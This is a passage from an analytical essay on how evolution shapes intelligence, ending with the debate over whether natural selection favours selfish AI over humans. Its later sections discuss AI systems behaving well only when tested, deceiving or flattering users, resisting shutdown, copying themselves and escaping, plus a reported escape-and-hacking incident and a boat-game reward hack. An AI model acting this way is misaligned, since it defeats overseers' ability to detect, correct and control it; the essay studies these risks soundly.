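*Prochlorococcus* has also lost the gene for catalase, an enzyme that breaks down toxic hydrogen peroxide. It survives because other microbes remove the peroxide from the water around it. This case inspired the Black Queen hypothesis, the idea that organisms lose functions that take resources to maintain when their neighbours supply them. The name refers to the queen of spades, which players try to avoid in the card game Hearts.

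The review *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* explains that the advantage of losing such a function depends on how common it still is. In an invented example, full protection from peroxide adds 10 points to a cell's growth and making the enzyme subtracts 3, so cells that make it gain 7. Cells without the gene avoid that loss, but they are protected only in proportion to the share of cells that still make the enzyme. They gain nearly 10 if all the others make it and 5 if half do. The two kinds do equally well when 70% of cells make the enzyme, so the population settles there and selection simplifies only some of the cells.

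*Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* points out that the helpers help only because the benefit leaks out of their cells, and that if too little leaks, losing the function is a disadvantage. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* followed individual *E. coli* cells that could no longer make an amino acid. Normal neighbours leaked so little of it that these cells grew poorly, and they grew even worse in clusters, where they used up the small supply. These cells had an advantage only when the researchers added amino acids or when leakage passed a threshold.

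Gene loss may even help new functions evolve. *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis* found this in a mathematical model, but only when making the shared product was enough of a burden.

The Black Queen hypothesis is harder to apply to animals that live in groups than to bacteria, and Jeremy DeSilva's similar idea that shared knowledge let human brains shrink faces the same difficulties. A bacterium can drop a single function by losing one gene, but brain size depends on many genes, and the same brain tissue often serves several abilities. *Prochlorococcus* also benefits without doing anything when its neighbours' catalase cleans the water, whereas a person needs a fairly capable brain to learn from other people.

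## What one planet's history can show about intelligence

As far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence has evolved once, on one planet, and everyone who asks how likely that was belongs to the species in which it happened. Researchers can't rerun that history to count how often such intelligence evolves, as they can when they run a population of computer programs fifty times to see how often a difficult ability appears.

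### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Suppose a million planets have life, and intelligent beings evolve on either 900,000 of them or only one. In both cases, any being who looks back over its own planet's history will find that intelligence evolved there. Finding this on Earth therefore gives us no reason to favour 900,000 over one.

This is an observer-selection effect, a bias that arises because observations can come only from places with observers. There are a great many planets, so intelligence may evolve on some of them even if it is very unlikely to evolve on any given one. The effect would matter less if Earth were the only planet where life could have arisen. Our existence would then favour the view that intelligence evolves easily, because otherwise there would probably be nobody here.

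How many times other animals became clever and when humans appeared are better evidence, because both could have been different and there would still be someone on Earth to study them.

### Replaying the tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape, to the time of the earliest complex animals, and letting it run again. Many of those animals left no living descendants, and he thought nobody watching at the time could have predicted which lineages would survive. If survival depended on chance, a replay would almost certainly produce nothing like a human. Biologists call this contingency: the outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently.

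Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who had studied the same fossils, replied by pointing to convergence, the separate evolution of similar traits in different lineages. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes independently. If evolution repeatedly produces similar traits, losing any one lineage matters less, because another will probably evolve them. He argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable on a planet like ours.

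Clever animals give his view some support. Crows, some dolphins and some octopuses use tools. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals. The octopus is the most impressive case because its last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny worm. Crows and dolphins are less independent cases, since they inherited their basic brain plan from the same early vertebrates as we did.

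So flexible problem-solving has evolved more than once. But none of these animals has technological intelligence, the kind that lets a species accumulate knowledge and tools over generations until it can build a radio. More brainpower alone might not give it to them. Dolphins have no hands and can't light a fire under water. Most octopuses live only a year or two and die too early to teach their young anything.

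We can't count humans as a success among the clever lineages because of the observer-selection effect: without that success, nobody would be here to count. If we take crows, parrots, octopuses, dolphins and elephants as the other lineages, we have no successes in five cases. Even if each had a 45% chance of developing technology, all five would fail about one time in twenty. If the chance were one in a million, they would nearly always fail. We therefore can't tell from five failures whether the step is fairly likely or almost impossible.

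Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved more than once among our close relatives, and that our own species could have taken over the niche and driven the rest to extinction. Researchers still debate whether this happened to the Neanderthals.

### Mayr against Sagan

In 1995, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated whether to search for radio signals from other civilisations. They agreed that life is probably common in the universe, but disagreed about whether it often becomes intelligent. Their exchange appeared in a little-known newsletter, according to Slijepcevic's *The Astrobiological Cat*, and a magazine reprinted it as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996).

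Mayr's best argument was a comparison with eyes. He said that when selection favours something, it tends to evolve many times, and eyes have evolved independently scores of times. High intelligence has evolved once, in one small branch of one order of mammals, out of perhaps 50 billion species that have ever lived. He could think of only two explanations: either selection does not favour high intelligence, since millions of species do well without it, or it is extraordinarily hard to acquire. He gave more weight to the second, citing the brain's energy needs and a theory that large brains could evolve only after our ancestors left the trees, which freed mothers' arms to carry helpless babies.

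Sagan accepted that evolution has no foresight, but held that "other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid". He also saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Another planet would not have to repeat the steps that led to humans, because any creature that could build a radio telescope would count. Each route to such a creature might be unlikely, but there might be so many that one usually succeeds.

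Mayr replied that if being smart were better, bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart too. Sagan answered that some did, because our ancestors were single-celled.

Mayr has the better case on whether selection generally favours intelligence. Other things are rarely equal, because a brain uses energy that could go into offspring, and a plant, which can't move, would gain little from thinking. The trend Sagan saw is also much narrower than he implied, since Venditti and colleagues found it in only three orders of mammals.

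Sagan had the stronger argument about other planets. He pointed out that Mayr could not treat Earth as typical when counting the species that did not become highly intelligent and then ignore the one that did. If each species has a 1 in 50 billion chance of becoming highly intelligent, a planet that produces 50 billion species has a 63% chance of producing at least one that does. High intelligence could therefore be common among planets even if very few species evolve it.

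But Sagan's own estimate has the same weakness. He assumed, for illustration, that about half of suitable planets would have a technical civilisation after five billion years, because Earth took 4.6 billion. Because of the observer-selection effect, we can't infer from Earth's case how often such civilisations arise on other planets. Sagan acknowledged this when he wrote that neither side's arguments were compelling and that the only way to find out was to listen for signals.

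### Carter's hard steps

When humans appeared might tell us more about how readily intelligence evolves than the fact that we appeared at all. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He saw no reason why evolution should take about as long as a star takes to burn its fuel, since the two processes are largely unrelated. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to have appeared much earlier in Earth's history. He concluded that it usually takes far longer than a planet has, and that we are one of the rare exceptions.

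Carter called an evolutionary step hard if it would happen eventually but probably not in the time available. He explains this with dice in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Two sixes in a row are almost certain in a few hundred throws, but the chance of getting them in a dozen throws is only about one in four.

Now suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order. The chance that a planet completes one hard step by time t is roughly proportional to t, because each year adds about the same small chance. The chance that it completes all n is then proportional to t multiplied by itself n times:

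P(all steps done by time t) ∝ tⁿ

On most planets the steps are never completed. Among the few that do complete them, late finishes are much more common than early ones, because tⁿ rises steeply towards the end. If the planet stays habitable for a total time T, then on average

time left after the last step = T/(n + 1)

This is like dropping n points at random on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, and the last piece is the time left after the final step. The hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly through the planet's history.

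*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) points out that the same mathematics applies to some cancers. A cell must acquire several mutations to become cancerous, and each usually takes much longer than the animal's lifetime to appear in any one cell. Cancer rates do rise as a power of age, and researchers have used the exponent to estimate how many mutations are needed.

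If Earth's habitable period lasts 5.5 billion years and 1 billion remain, then 5.5/(n + 1) = 1, so n, the number of hard steps, is about 4.5. Carter originally estimated one or two hard steps because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years. By 2007 he put the remaining time at about one billion years and the number of steps between four and eight. His candidates included the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sex, large animals and civilisation.

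An estimate from a single date has a very wide margin of error, as the same formula shows.

| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance that less than 1 billion years is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 18% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 87% |

The timing of our arrival is a little unusual but not remarkable if intelligence takes one hard step, because we came late, and about equally unusual if it takes ten, because we came early. *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life* (2016) compared models with one hard step and with several, and found that the data slightly favoured the one-step model.

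The time remaining is also uncertain. In most earlier forecasts, land plants die out in about a billion years because a hotter Sun speeds up the weathering of rocks, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, used recent evidence that weathering depends less on temperature than previously thought. In their model, plants could last up to 1.86 billion years and would then die of heat instead. If Earth has been habitable for 4.4 billion years, the estimated number of hard steps falls to 4.4/1.86, or about 2.4. Fewer hard steps might mean that intelligence is more common than Carter thought, though Graham and colleagues note that even one hard step can be so improbable that almost no planet completes it.

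### Was anything hard at all?

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves quickly, because he could think of no reason it would then have taken so long to appear on Earth. Mills and colleagues think the lack of oxygen is such a reason. The air held almost no oxygen until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and levels did not settle near today's until 420 to 400 million years ago. People can't live long-term with less than about 53–59% of today's oxygen, judging by the highest human settlements, and an open fire needs about 88%. Humans could therefore have lived on Earth only in about the last 9% of its history, however easily intelligence evolves.

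They also give three reasons why something that seems to have happened once need not have been improbable. One is that other instances may have died out without trace. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

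The first lineage to evolve something may fill the niche and prevent later ones from getting started. It may also change the world so much that the event can't happen again. For example, life began when the air had no oxygen, and later organisms added oxygen to it.

Carter had already considered the oxygen argument. He wrote that if the favourable period began only when oxygen rose, the estimate would return to one or two hard steps. But he thought it more plausible that one of the hard steps, such as the evolution of sex, had caused the rise by leading to more varied life and more buried carbon. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis was producing oxygen, the later rise may have been bound to happen eventually.

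The disagreement therefore depends on whether Earth's oxygen was bound to rise. If it was, the late arrival of humans needs no further explanation, but if it took a lucky event, there was still a hard step, in the atmosphere rather than in the evolution of brains. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter, and they propose looking for oxygen on other Earth-like planets. If many old ones have it, a hard step before oxygen rises becomes less likely.

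None of this would settle how strongly selection favours larger brains. Intelligence might evolve easily wherever there are animals if the hard steps were the origin of life and of complex cells, but it might be rare even on planets full of animals if the last step was the hard one. The date at which humans appeared is consistent with both possibilities.

### Does intelligence last?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, looks at what happens to a species after it becomes intelligent. He thinks we judge success by what we happen to be good at, and argues that how long a lineage lasts is a fairer measure. He grants that general intelligence, the ability to solve almost any kind of problem, has been very powerful. It let humans settle every continent and grow from perhaps a few hundred thousand people to over eight billion.

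*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, a short time compared with several lineages that lack general intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as we have, and cyanobacteria for around three billion. Sharks and crocodilians are also far older than we are.

Klotz also finds no sign that clever animals did better in mass extinctions. Studies link survival to traits such as small bodies and broad diets. He adds that, according to Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2016), larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction today.

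His most distinctive claim, which he calls the "existential risk paradox", is that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to its owners' survival. Humans took roughly 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Engineered diseases could be a further threat. He thinks such threats follow from the nature of general intelligence, because the understanding that lets people cure a disease also lets them design one.

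Klotz then applies the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can. He argues that even a well-aligned AGI would have the same liability, because its power to change the world could exceed its ability to foresee the results, whereas most people who worry about AGI fear that its goals will conflict with what humans want. He wants the people who build AGI to show that the risks are manageable, but he doesn't call for a ban. He also argues that if such systems might be conscious, their makers would owe them a fair chance to flourish.

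### Testing Klotz's argument

Klotz's comparison of ages doesn't work as it stands, because it sets one species against whole groups. Many species of horseshoe crab have come and gone in 450 million years. Mayr guessed that an average species lasts about 100,000 years. Ours has already lasted three times as long, but it is widespread and numerous, and Mayr thought such species often last for millions of years. We also don't know how much longer ours will last. Klotz makes the same mistake with biomass when he compares the weight of all plants and all bacteria with that of a single species.

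A fair comparison would need several generally intelligent lineages that began long ago, and there are none. General intelligence is recent, so lineages that have it can't have a long record, whatever its effect on survival. Klotz also picks his examples from living lineages, a survivorship bias he acknowledges, since countless lineages without general intelligence have died out. Horseshoe crabs show that a lineage can last a long time without general intelligence, but not that having it would have shortened their history.

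His evidence from mass extinctions is weak too. He counts ammonites, shelled relatives of squid, among the complex animals that perished, but he is referring to their complex buoyancy control, which has little to do with thinking. He notes that studies of the end-Cretaceous extinction don't list brain size among the traits that helped animals survive, but the researchers may not have tested it. Dembitzer and colleagues did test it for the late Quaternary extinctions and found that larger-brained mammals survived somewhat better.

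Persistence is also only one measure of success, as Klotz admits. Selection within a population could strongly favour general intelligence even if that intelligence harmed the lineage in the long run.

The existential risk paradox is the strongest part of Klotz's case, because it doesn't depend on the age of horseshoe crabs. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how a small risk of self-destruction could outweigh the protection technology provides. If natural causes would end a species like ours after about a million years on average, the risk is roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. If technology removed all of that risk, for example by deflecting asteroids and stopping plagues, but added a 1 in 1,000 chance of self-destruction per century, the species would last only about 100,000 years on average. The conclusion depends entirely on the real risk, which Klotz doesn't estimate.

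Humans' survival so far is not reassuring. The observer-selection effect applies here too, since a species that had destroyed itself could not consider its record. But Klotz concludes from only one case that self-endangerment is a general feature of intelligence. He also overstates how unusual self-endangerment is. Grazing animals on an island can strip it bare and then starve, although they cannot threaten their whole species across several continents.

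Astronomers have detected no other civilisations, and Klotz suggests this may be because intelligent species tend to destroy themselves before they spread through space. This is speculative, as he acknowledges. If Carter is right, hardly any civilisations would have evolved, so we would expect to detect none even if no civilisation ever destroyed itself. Mills and colleagues also point out that astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky's possible signals.

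The fossil record doesn't support the step to AGI. An AI system doesn't have to reproduce or belong to a species, and people can choose what tools it may use and when to switch it off. Only the argument about dual use carries over. It is reasonable because good intentions don't guarantee foresight, and a well-aligned system could still help someone build something that nobody knows how to control. But that danger depends on how much power people give the system and how carefully they use it, as well as its intelligence. A very capable AI that can only check mathematical proofs poses much less of this risk than a less capable one that runs a laboratory.

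## The argument from natural selection to machine supremacy

The idea that evolution will put machines in charge is almost as old as the theory of natural selection. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), note that many early predictions of this kind assumed that evolution drives life towards ever greater intelligence. Studies of animals don't support that assumption, but a more careful version of the argument doesn't need it.

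### Hendrycks's argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Hendrycks, who directs the research group Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, he thinks the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and people could lose control of their future.

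He begins with Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems will vary, because armies, firms and individuals want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones, because developers modify earlier versions and reuse designs and data even when they train a system from scratch. And some systems will spread faster than others, because users adopt some and abandon others. Web browsers already evolve this way. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to rivals such as Google's Chrome, and its replacement is built on the same technology as Chrome.

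Competition then rewards systems that gain influence. In Hendrycks's story, a firm at first checks everything its AI system does, but stops after months without an error. Later it gives the system vaguer orders, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse lose to competitors that delegate more. Some firms tell their systems "don't break the law", while others settle for "don't get caught breaking the law". The second instruction allows more options, so systems that follow it earn more, and other firms copy them. A system that is hard to switch off, perhaps because daily operations depend on it, will also last longer.

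By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions are selfish in this sense when they kill rivals' cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. An AI system that takes over someone's job often counts too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even includes systems that help people develop more intelligent AI that is harder to understand. The definition is so broad that a mechanical loom would probably meet it. Examples of selfish AI are therefore easy to find, but they are weak evidence that AI systems will deceive their owners or resist being switched off.

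Hendrycks also asks whether the processes that make animals kind to one another could protect people. Animals help others that may return the favour, but a far more capable AI system would gain little from our help. They also help relatives, when

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Kin selection gives AI systems no reason to help us, because they aren't related to us. Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards, but his point still holds. Groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups, but once people have nothing to contribute, a group of AI systems alone would do better than a mixed one. More intelligent systems might discover moral truths, but this would protect us only if such truths exist, are good for humans and guide what the systems do.

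His proposed remedies start with the rewards that developers use in training, which have loopholes. In a boat-racing game, one AI system kept circling the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than completing the course. He therefore wants developers to inspect systems' inner workings as well, and to build in something like a conscience that blocks harmful plans. He also proposes regulation and coalitions of cooperative AI systems that restrain the others. He thinks each measure has flaws, but that combining them would be much safer than relying on any single one.

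### Influence without intelligence

The argument depends on selection for influence, which is not the same as selection for intelligence. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, the lancet liver fluke, a parasitic worm with a very simple nervous system, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will swallow them both. The fluke controls the ant without being more intelligent than it. Likewise, a mediocre payroll program that would take years to replace could outlast a brilliant program that is easy to delete.

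Hendrycks's argument that AI will reach superhuman intelligence rests on a separate forecast about engineering. Computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons, and a system that thought a million times faster than a person would do the equivalent of 11 days of human thinking every second. It could also copy itself perfectly and add new hardware. These advantages may be decisive, but they would matter just as much if natural selection played no part in AI development. If they don't materialise, selection for influence alone might produce systems that are widespread and troublesome but don't rule over people.

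He also treats automation as a sign that selection favours AI over humans. Automation is evidence that machines can replace people in particular jobs, but not that they reduce the number of people. Working horses became much rarer after tractors arrived because people stopped breeding them. Human numbers don't depend on employers' demand for workers in that way, so the comparison would hold only if machines took control of food, land or other things people need to live.

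### Bostrom, Gershenson, the accelerationists and Menezes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined a future in which people could copy minds as software and the most productive copies multiplied fastest. Minds that spent time on music, jokes or hobbies would lose out to minds that only worked. In a bleaker version, minds would hand more and more of their thinking to efficient modules, until nobody in a complex and highly productive economy was conscious. Bostrom thought that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such outcomes.

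In Bostrom's scenario, intelligent beings compete, and their intelligence may keep increasing while everything that people value disappears. This outcome is possible if copying them takes few resources and nobody restrains the competition. Bostrom did not claim to know that either condition would hold.

The computer scientist Carlos Gershenson claims more generally that intelligence tends to rise whatever a system is made of. The most intelligent systems on Earth have become more intelligent over time, but a passive trend would produce the same pattern. If this is a claim about what selection usually does, it conflicts with much of the biological evidence, including the smaller brains of migratory songbirds and the shrinking of Spiegelman's RNA.

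Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, comes closest to saying that the rise of machine intelligence is a law of nature. Its founders appeal to the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter driven by an energy source tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more energy. They see life, markets and AI as products of this tendency, and conclude that people should speed AI up instead of resisting it.

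Even if England is right, the conclusion doesn't follow. A forest fire dissipates energy very quickly without any intelligence. Selection can also favour using less energy, as it probably did in cavefish. And we can't infer what we ought to want from a tendency in physics. Hendrycks thinks evolution may well favour AI, but he finds it alarming that some technologists would welcome that outcome. He argues that unrestrained competition could be bad for the AI systems too.

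Telmo Menezes argued in "Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually" (2016) that an advanced AI system needs evolutionary pressure to keep acting. If a system can rewrite its own goal, the easiest way to succeed is to choose a goal it has already met, which leaves it nothing to do. Only systems under pressure to persist would remain active, and he thought people could not control such systems if they were superhuman.

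Menezes's argument depends on how a system judges a change to its goal. A system designed to cure a disease might judge every plan by whether it cures the disease. Replacing the goal would then look like a failure, so the system would have a reason to keep it. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) lists this tendency to protect one's current goal among the drives that theorists such as Bostrom expect in advanced AI. Menezes may be right about systems that value only a high score on some internal counter, but he doesn't show that every advanced system would be like that.

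### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space" of evolving populations. Each dimension of the space is a feature that populations have to different degrees, such as how accurately their members copy themselves or how much success depends on an individual's own traits instead of luck. Typical cases of natural selection lie in one region, with marginal cases further away. Most computer viruses are marginal, for example, because they multiply without producing new variants.

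AI development differs from a typical case in several ways.

| Feature | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Where new versions get their traits | A few parents | Many earlier systems, including rivals' |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Source of changes | Random mutation and recombination | Largely engineers with some idea of the effects |
| What decides which versions spread | Survival and reproduction without a plan | People's choices |

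The last difference matters most to their argument. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they cover breeding as well as selection in the wild. But the two can produce opposite results. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses the broad definition to show that selection applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

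They call a system domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, AI systems have so far been domesticated. GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from mutated copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Boudry and Friederich also reject the idea that competition must erode safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer under strict regulation.

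The airline example shows that competition can improve safety, but it may not carry over to AI. Plane crashes kill an airline's own customers, so passengers have a strong reason to choose a safer rival. An AI system might benefit its user while harming other people, in which case the user has less reason to switch. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulators of nuclear power can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, whereas general-purpose AI could go wrong in very many ways.

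They agree with Hendrycks on one point, that blind selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power. Boudry repeated this position in May 2026 in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, where he wrote that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

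### Can people breed something cleverer than themselves?

Boudry was responding to *Evolvable AI*, a paper published the month before by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. In their abstract on The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domestication and going feral, but they think AI is closer to being feral than Boudry does.

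Their main objection to the comparison with domestic animals is that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which affects whether people can control them, whereas farmers select cows for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't. The neurologist Steven Novella makes a similar point on his blog, The NESS (2026), where he writes that nobody has yet bred an animal more intelligent than humans.

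In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than the best human players without becoming harder to control. He thinks greater ability doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate. Programmers would have to build in that desire, or thousands of generations of blind selection would have to produce it.

Chess programs show that a system can be capable without being ambitious. But they are a poor test of whether breeders can control an animal cleverer than themselves, because a chess program has no information about its makers or how they choose between programs. A system that had this information could choose to behave well only when it expected a test. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. But training could produce a slightly selfish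 system by accident, and selection would then favour it if its makers failed to notice. Boudry and Friederich are right that this would have to continue uncorrected over many generations, and nobody has shown that it would.

The two sides also disagree about how much control people have already lost. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly picks an AI coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. Boudry answers that people chose the tests, which include fixing software bugs, so people still decide what counts as success. He seems to be right about this system. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also note that when developers publish a model for anyone to copy and modify, many users do the selecting. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who bred animals without any central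 plan, and adds that users with different tastes will select for different traits. Selection by many users makes a single selfish type of AI less likely to take over, but it also makes it harder to stop one user who breeds AI carelessly.

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that people will be able to judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and that this makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find in tests. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accepted that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argued that they could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

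Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but breeders sometimes made mistakes. He and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. Such mistakes were also easier to contain than a failed AI might be, because a potato can't copy itself to another farm overnight.

Boudry goes too far when he claims that a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. A model that seems more helpful than it is may win users, and developers may base its successor on it. Both Boudry and Hendrycks mention AI systems that flatter their users. These systems suggest that people can breed for what pleases them and get something they don't want. Even if apparent deception is mostly imitation of human writing, as Boudry thinks, it can spread just as well as deliberate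 deception, because selection acts on what a system does.

A reader commenting below that essay mentions the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The incident makes an accidental release easier to imagine, but it was not natural selection, which would require escaped copies to multiply and pass on their differences.

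If AI did go feral, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that imperfect attempts to remove it would favour the copies best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, but expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, but admits that humans are an exception, having helped wipe out many large mammals. This exception is a problem for his argument because humans were newcomers far more intelligent than those mammals. Boudry answers that people, unlike the mammals, would have obedient AI systems to help them.

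### When human choice stops being enough

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% but offered only verbal arguments and no formal model. Cowen wanted a model to include the facts that people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, and that they can reward systems for good work and stop investing in those that shirk.

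Hendrycks does mention a formula, the Price equation, which relates changes in a population to differences in copying. In its simplest form, when copies resemble their originals exactly,

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is how many copies it leaves, and Cov(w, z) is their covariance, which is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Selfishness therefore rises if selfish systems leave more copies and falls if they leave fewer. The equation is correct, but it doesn't show which of these will happen.

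A small invented model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose an obedient system leaves one copy per round, and a selfish one leaves on average

w = h(1 − s)(1 + b) + (1 − h)(1 + g)

Here h is the share of copying that people decide, and s is the chance that they detect a selfish system and scrap it. An undetected selfish system seems more useful than an obedient one by a fraction b. Where AI systems copy themselves or choose their own successors, selfish systems have an advantage of g. The table uses b = 0.1 and g = 0.5.

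| Copying decided by people | Chance of detection | Copies left by a selfish system | Selfish share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.88 | Falls |
| 100% | 5% | 1.05 | Rises |
| 90% | 20% | 0.94 | Falls |
| 70% | 20% | 1.07 | Rises |

When people make every decision, they need to catch only about 9% of selfish systems in each round to keep selfishness from spreading. This supports Boudry and Friederich, since weak selective breeding can outweigh a commercial advantage. But if detection falls to 5%, selfish systems grow from 1% of the total to half in about 104 rounds, even though people still make every choice. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this danger in judging systems only by their behaviour.

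At a detection rate of 20%, selfishness also spreads once people decide less than about 81% of the copying. The outcome depends on who decides which systems get copied, not on how much of the work AI does. An AI system can write most of a successor's code while people still choose whether to release it. Human selection weakens when AI systems also design the tests, judge the results or launch copies on their own.

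Handing over those decisions would be harmful only if g is positive. An obedient system might choose obedient successors, in which case g would be negative and delegation would strengthen domestication. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent systems would probably plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. They may be right, and such planning would rule out Hendrycks's mechanism, but machine supremacy would still be possible because the AI systems' plans could leave people with no say.

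People could also lose power while remaining the only breeders. Estep doubts that AI development has much in common with natural selection, since it lacks large populations, regular new variation and generations that die. He argues that the people who control AI systems already protect them, improve them and seek resources for them, because this serves those people's own purposes. More and more decisions then pass to the systems, even if the systems have no ambition of their own. In the model, this could happen with h at 100% and every system obedient. Domestication keeps AI useful to its owners, but the more useful a system is, the more decisions people will hand over to it.

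### Favoured, likely or inevitable

An outcome is favoured if selection pushes towards it, likely if it will probably happen once everything else is taken into account, and inevitable if nothing could prevent it. Even in ordinary genetics, a favoured outcome can be unlikely. Selection favours a new mutation that gives its carriers a 1% advantage, but in a large population the mutation has only about a 2% chance of becoming established, because most new mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare.

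Writers on AI often move from saying that AI might evolve to saying that it will. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote that evolvable AI "may soon emerge", while the headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* called it inevitable that autonomous systems would follow the path of Darwinian evolution.

| Argument | What it claims | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
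| Hendrycks | Selfish AI will probably become the most influential | Favoured if human selection is weak or easily fooled |
| Bostrom | Competition could remove what people value | Possible, and favoured if nobody restrains competition |
| Gershenson | Intelligence tends to rise on any substrate | Favoured in some niches |
| Effective accelerationism | Physics drives the growth of intelligence | None of the three |
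| Menezes | People can't control superhuman AI that evolves | None of the three without his assumption about goals |
| Müller and colleagues | Uncontrolled AI evolution may be close | Favoured once AI copies itself freely |
| Estep | Control may pass to AI through its owners' choices | Possible without any selfish AI |

Hendrycks does not claim that selfish AI is inevitable, since he thinks global coordination could prevent the competition that drives his argument. To show that it is likely, and not just favoured by selection, he would need to estimate how often people will detect selfish systems and how much copying they will leave to AI. Boudry and Friederich show that selfish AI isn't inevitable, and that selection needn't favour it while people choose well. They don't show that people will keep choosing well, and Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually. Selection also needn't set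 humans and AI against each other. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a speculative idea from the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI could come to function as a single evolutionary individual, much as two microbes once merged to form complex cells.

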